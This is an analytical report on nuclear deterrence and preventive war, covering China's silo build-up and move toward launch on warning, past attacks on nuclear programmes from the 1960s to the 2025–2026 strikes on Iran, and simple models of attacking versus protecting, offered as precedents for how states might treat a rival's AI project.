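Empty silos work as decoys only while the attacker cannot tell which silos are empty. It then has to fire 440 warheads at empty silos or accept that about 70 missiles will probably survive. The Pentagon says it knows roughly how many silos are loaded but has not said whether it knows which ones. According to Cunningham, Chinese military writers count secrecy among the advantages of silos, because a closed lid hides both the state of the missile and any preparations to launch. A missile on a truck loses this secrecy when the truck leaves its garage. China may also have had doubts about the survival, communications or cost of its mobile missiles.

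China also cannot retaliate from empty silos. If it waits for the attack to land before firing, 4 silo missiles survive if 100 silos are loaded, and 13 survive if all are. Even 13 single-warhead missiles would be near the low end of the 10 to 27 warheads that one study expected to survive from the whole Chinese force in 2017. The silos therefore protect China mainly by drawing warheads away from its other forces, unless China is willing to fire the silo missiles before the attack lands.

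China stores nearly all its warheads separately from its missiles. Kristensen and colleagues estimate, with considerable uncertainty, that only about 34 were on missiles in January 2026. They think this is tolerable because an attack would probably follow a period of rising tension, which would give China time to install the others. If an attack came without such a period, most of the silo missiles might still have no warheads.

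### China's move towards launch on warning

The last row of the table shows why launching before impact is tempting. The Pentagon believes China is working towards this ability, called "early warning counterstrike", and that the missiles in the new silos are very likely meant for it. China probably had five early-warning satellites by early 2025. They can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre in three to four minutes. Large ground radars can then confirm the detection. If the missile takes half an hour to arrive, Chinese leaders would have about 25 minutes to confirm the attack, agree on a response and launch their missiles from the silos. They would have less time if the missile came from a nearby submarine.

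Chinese forces have practised launching missiles quickly. In a November 2021 exercise, a battalion learned that an enemy missile would "kill" it in five minutes. The usual response was to evacuate, but the commander ordered his troops to launch on the spot. In December 2024, China fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre.

It is less clear whether China has adopted launch on warning as policy. Testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) described a "policy shift" toward this. Cunningham cites a study by Henrik Hiim, Taylor Fravel and Magnus Langset Trøan, which found that Chinese experts had discussed launch on warning but found no clear decision to adopt it. She adds that because an early-warning system takes so long to build, China may be acquiring the parts in case it wants them later. Kristensen and colleagues think the same equipment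 could support a plan to disperse and prepare the missiles in a crisis and fire them quickly after an attack.

A real commitment to launch on warning would require China to give up much of the control it has always insisted on. It would have to mount warheads on its missiles in peacetime, or at least early in a crisis, and two political bodies could not deliberate for long. President Xi Jinping has removed a series of senior officers from the missile force since 2023, so he may be reluctant to trust their successors with armed missiles. A false alarm like the one in the Soviet Union in September 1983 would also be more dangerous if China planned to fire before anything had exploded. The number of warheads China keeps on its missiles in peacetime would be better evidence of a change than the number of satellites or silos.

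### Why the build-up became so large

China's nuclear stockpile has more than doubled since 2015, when it was reasonable to expect a smaller expansion. That year, Cunningham and Fravel argued in *Assuring Assured Retaliation* that China would keep its second-strike strategy. The Belfer Center summarises their forecast as a modest expansion, more sophisticated forces and some ambiguity about China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Either the threat to Chinese missiles grew faster than they expected, or China's aims changed.

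Zhang argues that China's main enemy changed while its aim stayed the same. Chinese leaders came to see the United States as their main adversary after 2011, and they decided how large the new force should be during Xi's military reforms of 2015 and 2016. A force designed to hit Soviet cities then had to survive an attack by a much more capable opponent. If Zhang dates the decision correctly, the American missile defence review of 2019 and the interceptor test of 2020 cannot have caused it, although they may have confirmed it. China would have been reacting to earlier American weapons and to the advances it expected in American technology.

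Cunningham, writing eight years after the forecast, thinks the American threat explains only part of the build-up. Chinese experts had grown more worried about their missiles, but not enough to make hundreds of silos an obvious response. In 2016 they were still confident that a fairly small retaliatory strike would be enough to deter Washington. She infers that China now wants to eliminate the American ability to limit damage, a much more demanding goal.

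Preparing for a war over Taiwan could explain why the goal changed. American officials say Xi has told his armed forces to be able to take the island by 2027. A secure nuclear force would let China fight a conventional war there with less fear of American nuclear threats. The Pentagon believes Beijing increasingly wants its nuclear weapons to discourage outsiders from joining such a war. According to the testimony to the House of Representatives, the new forces give Chinese leaders "new options for nuclear coercion". Cunningham points out that this explanation assumes China's conventional war plans influence its nuclear plans.

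Tong Zhao puts more weight on politics. In a report for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), he asks whether China still has the limited goal of nuclear stability with the United States. Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted* describes his more recent view that Chinese leaders thought looking weak invited American assertiveness, and that they wanted to undermine America's confidence in its overall dominance. If he is right, the size of the arsenal matters because of how Washington reacts to it, and China might keep building even after its missiles were safe. Kristensen and colleagues also list national prestige and the wish to be a world-class military power among several likely motives.

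Much of the hardware fits all three explanations. A missile that can survive an American attack also discourages the United States from defending Taiwan and makes China look more powerful. Some other evidence is more useful for distinguishing between the explanations.

**Weapons for limited strikes.** A state that wants only to retaliate against American cities has little use for small, accurate weapons. The Pentagon thinks China is probably pursuing warheads with yields below 10 kilotons, and the DF-26, which can reach Guam, could deliver them. This is some of the best evidence that Taiwan is a motive for China's buildup. But China may want such weapons to answer a limited American strike, which its experts have worried about since the 2018 American nuclear posture review. Most of the roughly 300 DF-26 launchers probably have conventional missions, and in 2023 Cunningham thought China still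 lacked the large or varied short-range nuclear force needed for effective coercion.

The Chinese sources that Cunningham and Zhang rely on mostly discuss retaliation and survival. According to Semafor, however, Zhao thinks that many senior Chinese officials and experts do not know their government's nuclear strategy. If he is right, their writings are better evidence of what experts feared than of why Xi approved so many silos. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) similarly wrote that experts had long wanted gradual modernisation, but that the larger change came when political leaders stopped thinking that other priorities mattered more.

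**Arms control.** A government that worried only about American missile defences would have reason to seek limits on them. But China suspended its nuclear talks with the United States in April 2024, and the Pentagon reports that China cites American policy on Taiwan as one reason for avoiding serious discussion. Zhao (2024) reports that Chinese officials have said clearly that the two countries should first stabilise their political relationship. This favours a political explanation, though a weaker state may also avoid talks to hide how many weapons it has.

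Zhang expects the eventual size of China's build-up to depend heavily on which missile defences and counterforce weapons the United States builds. If China mainly wants status or leverage, American restraint should make less difference. Warhead production slowed in 2024 without any American concession, but this may have more to do with the purges or a plutonium shortage than with strategy. Kristensen and colleagues think China's existing material is enough for about 1,000 warheads, while Zhang considers the shortage less of an obstacle than many people assume.

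The goal of assured retaliation explains the kinds of weapons China bought better than it explains the number. Mobile launchers, submarines, inland silos and early warning all make sense for a country that fears a disarming strike. Taiwan and Xi's view of China's place in the world probably also influenced the number. Even 1,000 Chinese warheads would be far fewer than the roughly 3,700 in the American stockpile, though American officials sometimes describe China as an equal. Kadlec (2026), in *Statement of Dr. Robert Kadlec*, told Congress that the United States would have to deter "two nuclear peers".

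### Whether China could have attacked instead

China never had the option of a disarming first strike. In the 1980s it could barely reach the continental United States. According to Cunningham, even a limited first strike in 2015 to gain leverage in a conventional war "would have been suicidal" unless Chinese leaders were very confident that Washington would back down.

China still has too few warheads to aim two at every American missile silo. The United States has about 400 land-based intercontinental missiles spread over 450 silos, so China would need 900 warheads, almost 50% more than it has. The American submarines at sea would survive in any case, and any one of them could do enormous damage to China.

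A smaller preventive attack, such as sabotage of American missile defence or satellite programmes, was at least physically possible. China has spent heavily on cyberattack capabilities and anti-satellite weapons, and the Pentagon says Chinese hackers have broken into critical American infrastructure. But Cunningham and the Pentagon describe these capabilities as tools for a crisis or war. There is no public evidence that China considered using them to stop the United States from developing better counterforce weapons, though it may have done so, since its planning records are closed.

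The Chinese case is therefore poor evidence that a threatened state will prefer protection to attack. China chose instead between protecting its missiles and leaving them vulnerable, and for a long time it mostly left them vulnerable. Improving their protection was also slow. If the main decisions date from 2015 and 2016, China took about four years to start the silos and was still working on them a decade after the decisions. The delay did China no serious harm partly because no American government attacked in the meantime.

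China could still use nuclear weapons first in a war over Taiwan. If American conventional strikes began destroying China's nuclear missiles along with its conventional ones, Chinese leaders might feel they had to fire their remaining nuclear missiles before losing them. The DF-26 missile makes this more likely because the same launcher can carry either kind of warhead, and an American commander may be unable to tell which. Kristensen and colleagues think a larger and safer arsenal could make Chinese leaders less likely to overreact, but it might also make them more willing to start the war.

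## When states attacked a rival's nuclear programme

The United States, the Soviet Union and China held back in the three cases in this report, but governments in a similar position have attacked at other times. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007, and joined the United States in bombing Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 and again in 2026. None of the three targets had nuclear weapons. The United States made plans to attack China's nuclear programme in 1963–1964, before China's first nuclear test, and the Soviet Union threatened China in 1969, when it had a handful of weapons, but neither superpower attacked.

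### American plans against China, 1963–1964

In January 1963 McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security assistant, told the director of the CIA that Kennedy thought a nuclear-armed China would be "intolerable". Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, traced what followed through declassified documents. The Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff how to make China accept a nuclear test ban. In April the Chiefs listed sabotage or invasion by Chinese Nationalist forces from Taiwan, a naval blockade, a South Korean invasion of North Korea, conventional air attacks on nuclear facilities and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon.

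General LeMay, who signed the covering memo, nevertheless called it "unrealistic to use overt military force". He warned of retaliation and escalation, and thought the prospects would be much better if Moscow cooperated. His caution carries some weight because he had planned to destroy Soviet bombers on the ground.

In July 1963 Kennedy instructed his envoy, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Premier Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested, and said that a nuclear-armed China would become more restrained. In September Kennedy discussed a commando raid with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, but doubted that aircraft carrying 300 to 500 men could reach a site as remote as Baotou without being shot down.

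By mid-December, after Kennedy's death, the Joint Chiefs had a plan for conventional air raids. It required many sorties, which is probably why they also proposed studying a nuclear attack on the same sites.

Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, made the first detailed civilian analysis of an attack in April 1964. He estimated that it would delay China's nuclear programme by perhaps four or five years. American intelligence might have missed some targets, and China would probably rebuild underground with stronger air defences. China had no nuclear weapons, but it could retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in East Asia. Robert Johnson had already concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power in Asia, because American forces could reach China but Chinese forces could not reach the United States.

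His warning about missed targets was better founded than he knew. American analysts believed China's first bomb would use plutonium from a reactor at Baotou. There was no such reactor, and the bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou. Robert Johnson had information that the Lanzhou plant might be impossible to complete, but it had produced its first weapons-grade uranium in January. Baotou did process uranium for the programme, so a raid there might have caused some delay, but it would have missed Lanzhou, the most important plant.

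On 15 September 1964 President Johnson approved his advisers' recommendation to let China's nuclear test go ahead. They ruled out an unprovoked attack by the United States alone but kept open the possibility of attacking during a wider war, or together with the Soviet Union. Ten days later the Soviet ambassador showed no interest in joint action. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

Bundy later described all this as "talk, not serious planning or real intent". Burr and Richelson show that there was planning, though they found no sign that either president decided to attack. They attribute President Johnson's restraint mainly to his wish to avoid a war with China, which also limited what he did in Vietnam. The coming election probably mattered too. He could also wait, because a few Chinese bombs did not threaten the American deterrent. The United States hedged afterwards with trade controls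 and assurances to its allies, and officials used the expected Chinese missiles to justify work on missile defence.

China began to protect its programme without having been attacked. In March 1964 officials started looking for new sites for plants to make bomb material, which had to be "near mountains, scattered and concealed". Zhang, in *The History of Fissile-Material Production in China*, describes two campaigns to build such plants in the interior, one starting in 1964 and the other in the late 1960s. China planned to put one plant entirely underground but cancelled it before completion because construction took so long, according to *China's Historical Plutonium Production*. Chinese planners chose these locations with both superpowers in mind, so the American plans explain only part of the effort.

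### Soviet threats against China in 1969

In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a small disputed island in the Ussuri River. The Soviet Union responded with force, offers of talks and nuclear threats, as Gerson (2010) recounts in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict*. Soviet radio told Chinese listeners that their country had no defence against Soviet rockets. In June Soviet bombers moved to Siberia and Mongolia and practised strikes on Chinese nuclear facilities. In August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official over lunch what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed those facilities. The United States had asked the Soviet Union much the same question six years earlier.

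Chinese leaders dismissed the threats at first. They changed their minds after 27 August, when the director of the CIA told reporters that Moscow had been asking other Communist governments how they would react to an attack.

The CIA estimated that China had fewer than ten medium-range missiles and a few bombers, all of which a capable enemy could have destroyed in a first strike. Mao had said the previous November that China could not be counted as a nuclear country. His government therefore threatened to answer even a nuclear attack with a long ground war fought by hundreds of millions of people.

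China also took precautions. City residents dug air-raid shelters, officials prepared to move critical industries out of the large cities, and the leaders left Beijing before border talks with the Soviet Union began there on 20 October. Two days before the talks, Defence Minister Lin Biao put China's missile forces on alert without first asking Mao, although he insisted that only Mao could approve a launch. It was the only such alert China is known to have ordered. The Soviet threats had made China negotiate, as Moscow wanted, but had also moved it closer to using its missiles.

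It is unclear how close the Soviet Union came to attacking China. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet defector, wrote that Defence Minister Grechko favoured a massive nuclear strike and that a senior officer, Nikolai Ogarkov, argued that it would mean world war. Gerson finds no evidence that the leadership seriously considered a nuclear strike, but some evidence that it gave more thought to a conventional strike on China's nuclear sites. At the time, the State Department put the chance of an attack at well below half, while Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, took the possibility more seriously.

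Most Soviet military specialists worried about the Chinese army rather than Chinese nuclear retaliation. The army could have threatened Vladivostok and the Trans-Siberian Railway and drawn the Soviet Union into an endless war. American analysts thought Moscow would also have to consider whether it could find every Chinese weapon and whether China would rebuild. Since the threats achieved their immediate purpose, the crisis does not show what Moscow would have done if China had refused to talk.

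### Israel's attacks on Iraq and Syria

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad that had not yet begun operating. Iraq had no nuclear weapons and no missile that could reach Israel, and it was fighting a war with Iran. It did not retaliate at the time. Ten years later, during the Gulf War, it fired about forty missiles at Israel.

The raid destroyed the reactor, but historians and strategists still argue about whether it delayed an Iraqi bomb. *The Begin Doctrine*, published by the Israeli research institute INSS, credits the raid with delaying Iraq's programme for much longer than the damage alone would have. In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, Reiter doubts that the delay was substantial, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium and so would have contributed little to a bomb.

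Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* that the Osirak raid led Iraq to start a secret nuclear weapons programme, but also forced it to use a slower and more difficult method. Although the programme was very inefficient, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability a decade later.

On this account the raid hastened Iraq's decision to build a bomb but slowed the work that followed. If Saddam Hussein would eventually have used the reactor for weapons, the raid may have gained Israel time; otherwise, it helped create the danger it was meant to remove. Iraq's defeat in 1991 and the inspections that followed, which nobody could have foreseen in 1981, also contributed greatly to the long postponement that INSS describes.

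The Syrian case looks more successful. On 6 September 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor near Deir ez-Zor that Syria had been building in secret with North Korean help. Syria had no nuclear weapons, but it had chemical weapons and missiles that could reach Israeli cities, and it chose not to use them. Both governments kept quiet about what Israel had hit, which made it easier for President Assad not to retaliate. Israel did not publicly admit the attack until 2018.

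Chellaney argues in *Israel's preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear* (2025) that the raid delayed Syria's ambitions without ending them. But Syria is not publicly known to have built another reactor, and its civil war began less than four years after the raid, so no one can say how much of the delay came from the raid and how much from the war.

### Stuxnet and the bombing of Iran

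The attacks on Iran began with sabotage. The Stuxnet worm, which experts found in 2010, changed the speed of centrifuges at the Natanz plant while showing the operators normal readings. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially admitted it. Outside analysts estimated that the worm destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges.

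American officials reportedly thought the Stuxnet worm had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Sceptics pointed out that Iran replaced the broken machines within months and that its output of enriched uranium kept rising. Iran could have retaliated with missiles or through armed groups it supported, but at first it did not know about the attack. By the time it found out, the damage was modest and in the past. Stuxnet therefore shows that a government can sabotage a well-guarded programme without starting a war, but it is much weaker evidence that sabotage can stop one.

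Iran had built a second enrichment plant, Fordow, inside a mountain, where no Israeli bomb could reach it. IntelliNews' *Project 816* compares Fordow with the underground plant that China started building in the 1960s.

Israel began a much larger attack on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later with strikes on the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Iran had no nuclear weapons but had a large missile force, and it fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and some at an American base in Qatar. The missiles killed people and caused damage but did not stop the attack. The bombing badly damaged all three sites. Estimates of how long it delayed Iran's nuclear programme ranged from a few months, in an early American intelligence assessment, to one to two years, in a Pentagon estimate that July.

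Even the lower figure might have been enough if the attackers had been willing to wait. But Israel and the United States attacked again on 28 February 2026, less than nine months after the first attack, according to *IAEA Believes Enriched Uranium Stockpiles Stored at Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2026), a report by the Russian state media outlet Sputnik. The report gives Iran's alleged nuclear weapons programme as the reason.

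Any estimate of the total delay is uncertain because it depends on what happened to Iran's uranium. Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. *IAEA calls on Iran to 're-engage' as West pressures it with resolution* (Murphy, 2026) reported that in June 2026 Iran still had not told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, what had happened to this material or to the sites bombed a year earlier. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told Sputnik in July that he believed the uranium was still at the nuclear sites.

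Grossi had also said in June that inspectors would visit the enrichment plants under an interim deal between Washington and Tehran, according to India TV News' *Iran nuclear sites to face UN checks soon?* (2026). By late October he was still asking Iran to restore the inspectors' access. He reported no evidence that Iran had repaired the damaged facilities, according to the Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026). This suggests the bombing set back enrichment at the known sites by well over a year. It is weaker evidence about a small secret plant, which inspectors would struggle to find even with better access.

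Chellaney warned in June 2025 that Israel's attack might make an Iranian bomb inevitable. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* argues more cautiously that attacks may halt a programme for a time but can also drive it underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. Iraq after 1981 fits this description, but it is too early to tell whether Iran does.

### What Fuhrmann and Kreps found

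A few famous raids are a poor basis for general conclusions, because they leave out the attacks that governments considered and rejected. To correct for this, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case they could find from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another's nuclear facilities to delay its acquisition of nuclear weapons. They then tested which conditions made either more likely.

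The perceived threat mattered most. States were more likely to attack a rival's nuclear programme, or consider doing so, if the two had recently fought, if their foreign policy interests were far apart, or if the rival was highly autocratic. Fuhrmann and Kreps found little evidence that fear of military retaliation or international condemnation holds attackers back.

Another team reran the original data and got the same estimate for past violent conflict, 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, according to *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.9 to 4.8, so the effect is clearly positive but its size is very uncertain. Rerunning the same data cannot show whether Fuhrmann and Kreps coded the cases correctly.

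The finding about retaliation seems to conflict with the Chinese cases, in which American and Soviet officials worried a great deal about retaliation. This may be partly because the study counts attacks that governments seriously considered as well as those they carried out. A government that planned an attack and then dropped the plan for fear of retaliation would still count as willing. The study also concerns programmes in states without nuclear weapons, so it cannot show how the risk of nuclear retaliation affects a decision to attack.

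States have rarely attacked a rival's nuclear programme. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in non-nuclear states. Some, such as the Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway, took place during wars that had started for other reasons, so they are weak evidence of whether a government would start a war to stop a nuclear programme.

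### Attacks before the target had a usable deterrent

The main cases suggest that the danger is greatest before a programme has produced weapons that its owner could use after an attack.

| Target | Nuclear weapons | Other means of retaliation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1963–1964 | None | Large army near Taiwan and American bases | American plans, no attack |
| China, 1969 | Fewer than ten missiles, a few bombers | Huge army on the Soviet border | Soviet threats, no attack |
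| Iraq, 1981 | None | Very little | Israel bombed a reactor |
| Syria, 2007 | None | Missiles and chemical weapons | Israel bombed a reactor |
| Iran, about 2009–2010 | None | Missiles and allied armed groups | Covert sabotage |
| Iran, 2025 and 2026 | None | Large missile force | Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites |

None of the countries that Israel and the United States bombed could retaliate with nuclear weapons, so these attacks are not precedents for bombing an AI project in a nuclear-armed state. Iraq's missile attacks on Israel in 1991 are a closer parallel, because Israel almost certainly had nuclear weapons by then and Iraq aimed some of the missiles at the Israeli reactor at Dimona. But Iraq was already losing a war, and its missiles were far too inaccurate to do much harm to the Israeli programme.

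The 1969 crisis fits the pattern but is only weak evidence for it. China had nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union did not attack, but most Soviet specialists thought a first strike would leave China with nothing to fire. If they were right, China could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons, and its army protected it more than its missiles did. That army had already given Washington a reason for caution in 1964, when China had no bomb. At most, the missiles added some doubt about whether an attack would destroy them all.

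A few vulnerable weapons may even have put China in more danger, because they gave the Soviet Union a reason to attack without giving China a reliable way to retaliate. Khrushchev was unconcerned about the Chinese programme in 1963, and Soviet officials discussed destroying it only after it had produced weapons. By then the two countries were also fighting on the border, so the weapons were probably not the main cause of the change in the Soviet attitude.

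Some American officials also thought it was not too late to act after the first Chinese test. Taiwan's leader, Chiang Kai-shek, urged Washington in late 1964 to attack before China could deliver its bombs. In the spring of 1965, naval intelligence predicted that China would soon have missiles on submarines. Paul Nitze, by then secretary of the navy, and other navy officials proposed sinking the first such submarine on its maiden voyage. According to Burr and Richelson, the navy's fears were premature, since China did not test-launch a missile from a submarine until the early 1980s.

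## What explains the choice across the cases

Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq knowing that Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The Soviet Union had no comparable option against the United States in 1983, and China has never had one. The table compares the three main cases with the recent attacks on Iran. Its entries are rough judgements, and some changed over the period.

| | United States, 1949–1954 | Soviet Union, 1980s | China | Israel and the United States against Iran, 2025–2026 |
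|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of avoiding retaliation | Good at home at first, worse by 1954; poor in Western Europe | Almost none | Almost none | No nuclear retaliation, but missile fire almost certain |
| Feasibility and cost of protection | Feasible and fairly cheap, but mostly not in place | Good for retaliation, little use for saving the leaders | Feasible, but slow | Both attackers could already deter Iran with nuclear forces |
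| Expected loss | The nuclear lead, for good | The leaders and their power to order retaliation, while the missiles stayed | Most of its ability to retaliate, with no end in sight | An Iranian bomb, probably for good |
| Allied and moral constraints | Strong | Hardly tested | Hardly tested, apart from a promise not to use nuclear weapons first | Weak, since the two allies attacked together |
| Confidence in the forecast | High about the trend, low about the numbers | Leaders probably divided | High about the trend, low about how many missiles would survive | High about the uranium, lower about the intention |
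| Choice | Held back and built bombs and bombers | Held back, built Perimeter, signed a treaty | Held back, for decades with little protection | Attacked twice |

The risk of retaliation distinguishes the cases most clearly, but it does not explain the American one. In 1950 the United States could probably have attacked without suffering much damage at home. It differed from the attackers of 2025 mainly in what it stood to lose abroad, because its most important allies opposed a war and were within reach of the Soviet army.

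In *Preventive War*, Levy adds conditions beyond the size and speed of the expected decline. The motive to attack is stronger if the decline looks permanent and if leaders expect the rival to exploit its new strength. It is weaker if the declining state can find allies or arm itself instead. Levy observes that weaker states rarely start preventive wars against stronger rivals whose lead is growing, which was the position of the Soviet Union and China. By his criteria the American case was mixed. The expected shift was large and permanent, and NSC 68 assumed that Moscow would exploit it, but the United States had many allies and ample capacity to arm.

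### The commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides want, so there should always be some bargain that both prefer to fighting. A rising state could, for example, promise not to use its new strength to demand more. Fearon's 1995 paper *Rationalist Explanations for War* explains why its rival would not believe the promise. No authority above states can enforce it, and the rising state will have good reason to break it once it is stronger. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. The declining state may attack even if it does not expect the other side to attack later, because it "fears the peace it will have to accept". Admiral Radford expressed a fear of this kind when he forecast a showdown by 1959 or 1960.

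Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large a shift in power has to be for the declining state to prefer war. Suppose that war destroys a share d of the prize the two states are fighting over, and that the rising state's chance of winning will soon grow by Δ. If both states care enough about the future, the declining one prefers to fight now when Δ(1 − d) is greater than d. If war destroys 20% of the prize, the rising state's chance of winning has to grow by more than 25 percentage points. If war destroys half or more, no shift is large enough, because the chance would have to grow by more than 100 points.

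A full nuclear exchange would presumably destroy more than half of anything worth fighting over. The commitment problem therefore gives a state a reason to attack a nuclear-armed rival only if it expects to escape most of the retaliation. The decision thus depends heavily on the chance of a successful disarming strike, and the same fear of decline is more dangerous in a strong state than in a weak one.

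Powell also describes how war can start without a shift in power. A state may attack because deterring its rival year after year costs more than fighting once, and his example is Eisenhower's 1953 memorandum to Dulles. In the simplest version of the model, at least one side prefers war if it would permanently destroy a smaller share of their combined resources than they spend on arms. If the two spend a tenth, a war that destroyed less than a tenth would tempt one of them. A war that devastated Western Europe would have destroyed far more, so Eisenhower's search for a cheaper way to arm made better sense than an attack.

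Fearon notes that a rising state can get around the commitment problem by limiting the source of its new strength, so that its rival does not have to rely on a promise. The INF Treaty worked somewhat like this, because the United States destroyed its Pershing IIs instead of merely promising not to fire them. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay on the same problem, suggests that states should agree in advance how to share the power that AI brings.

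### A model of attack and protection

Commitment problems explain why a state might want to attack, but the state may still have something better to do. A simple model compares the two options:

- Attacking costs K + (1 − p)D + fL.
- Protecting costs C + rL.

K is what the attacker loses by the attack itself, including any allies. The chance of no retaliation is p, and D is the damage that retaliation would do. L is the loss if the threat comes true, and f is the chance that the threat survives an attack. C is the cost of protection, and r is the risk that remains afterwards.

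The numbers in the next table are purely illustrative. They put L at 100 and C at 5 throughout.

| | K | D | p | f | Cost of attacking | Attacking is cheaper if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak state | 20 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 120 | never |
| Strong state | 20 | 100 | 0.8 | 0 | 40 | r is above 0.35 |
| Covert sabotage | 2 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 37 | r is above 0.32 |

The weak state is certain to suffer retaliation if it attacks, so it would lose 120. If it protects its deterrent instead, it would lose at most 105, even if the protection is worthless and the feared loss is certain to follow. It therefore refrains from attacking however bad its protection is. The strong state would lose only 40 by attacking, so protection has to remove about two-thirds of the risk to be as good a choice.

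Covert sabotage has about the same expected loss as the strong state's attack, but for different reasons. Sabotage takes few resources and provokes little retaliation, so most of the loss comes from the 30% chance that the threat survives (f). If that chance were 60%, the expected loss would rise from 37 to 67, and sabotage would be better than protection only if protection left more than 62% of the risk in place. Sabotage that only delays a programme, as Stuxnet seems to have done, has a high f unless the attacker is willing to repeat it.

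Most of the constraints on the United States in the early 1950s belong in K. If losing Europe and its bases raised K from 20 to 85, the strong state's losses from attacking would total 105, and it would refrain even if protection were worthless. A strong state with much to lose abroad can therefore be in the same position as a weak one.

Doubts about the forecast also favour waiting. If the strong state thinks there is a 50% chance that the threat will ever develop, it should count only half of L. Attacking is then worthwhile only if protection leaves more than 70% of the risk. But uncertainty can also make an attack more likely. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) finds that peace holds if each state can see what the other is building, because the threat of preventive war deters the investment. If a state might be building in secret, its rival may strike without conclusive evidence.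 Both results can hold because doubt lowers the expected loss but also means that a government may not get proof in time.

The weak state's restraint depends on the assumption that the loss it fears is no worse than retaliation, and this assumption matters a great deal for AI. If L were 1,000 instead of 100, an attack would still cost the weak state 120, so it would attack if protection left more than 11.5% of the risk. Hendrycks and his co-authors in effect claim that a rival's superintelligence would be a loss of this size. But the attack would also have to work. If the threat had a 90% chance of surviving, attacking would cost 1,020, slightly more than relying on protection that did nothing. The Soviet Union and China were in roughly this position, because they could not have destroyed the American forces that threatened them.

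The model leaves out a state's ability to protect itself now and keep the option of attacking later, which makes protection more attractive while the forecast is uncertain. It also leaves out that protection may help the state learn about its rival. *Hedging for Better Bets* presents a model in which limited containment makes it less worthwhile for a rising state to fake good intentions. The rising state's cooperation is then more believable, so the declining state has less reason to go to war, even when the shift in power is large.

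Leaders may also weigh the harms of war and delay differently from the leaders in the model. Levy points out that elected leaders suffer the political damage of a war themselves but can leave the consequences of delay to their successors. On the other hand, he cites psychological research in which people take more risks when they face a loss, so a leader who sees only bad options may gamble on a war.

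### The first-strike threshold

Tan gives a formula for a nuclear first strike that is closely related to this model. I is the cost of the strike, π is the chance that it disarms the victim, and D is the damage from retaliation. A strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π.

When I = 20, D = 100 and π = 0.8, the prize has to exceed 50 to justify an attack. If π falls to 0.2, it has to exceed 500, and as π approaches zero the threshold grows without limit. If D rises to 1,000 and π stays at 0.8, the threshold is 275. Both a better second strike and a more destructive one make an attack harder to justify, unlike in Tan's model of the AGI race.

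The formula is a special case of the attack-or-protect model. I and π correspond to K and p, and the prize is the loss that the attacker avoids. The two match if protection does not exist (C = 0 and r = 1) and the threat survives whenever the strike fails to disarm the victim (f = 1 − p). With protection as an option, the loss that would justify an attack becomes

(K − C + (1 − p)D) / (r − f).

Suppose again that p is 0.8, so f is 0.2. Without protection, the threshold is 50. If a state can halve its risk at a cost of 5, the threshold rises to about 117. Imperfect protection can therefore raise the threshold substantially, even for a state with a good chance of a successful strike.

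The denominator also limits how far a very large loss can justify an attack. If the risk left after protection, r, is no greater than the risk left after an attack, f, then no loss is large enough to justify attacking, provided that attacking is worse in itself than protecting. A government that believed a rival's AI might destroy it would still have to ask whether an attack would reduce the danger more than protection would. An attack might not reduce it more if the rival could rebuild within a year or two.

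### Which cases can show that protection displaced attack

Protection replaced an attack only if the state would have attacked without the option to protect. In the model, this requires attacking to cost more than protecting but less than doing nothing, which costs L (100 in the example). The strong state meets this condition if r is below 0.35. The weak state never does, because its attack costs 120. *The Possibility Principle* (Mahoney and Goertz 2004) proposes a general rule of this kind for studying events that did not happen. Under that rule, we can learn about the causes of war from a case of peace only if war was possible.

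The Soviet case fails this test because Soviet defence officials had judged a first strike on American strategic forces hopeless long before Perimeter was ready. The Chinese case fails it too, and provides some evidence that restraint didn't require protection, since for decades China did little to protect its missiles and still didn't attack the United States.

Only the American case, between 1949 and 1954, could have shown that protecting a deterrent took the place of striking first. The United States was strong enough for an attack to look better than doing nothing, and some of its officers thought it was. But its leaders rejected preventive war before they had bought much protection, and in their papers they gave more weight to Europe, the allies and the uncertain results of a war. Most of the evidence therefore suggests that protection was not what led them to reject an attack.

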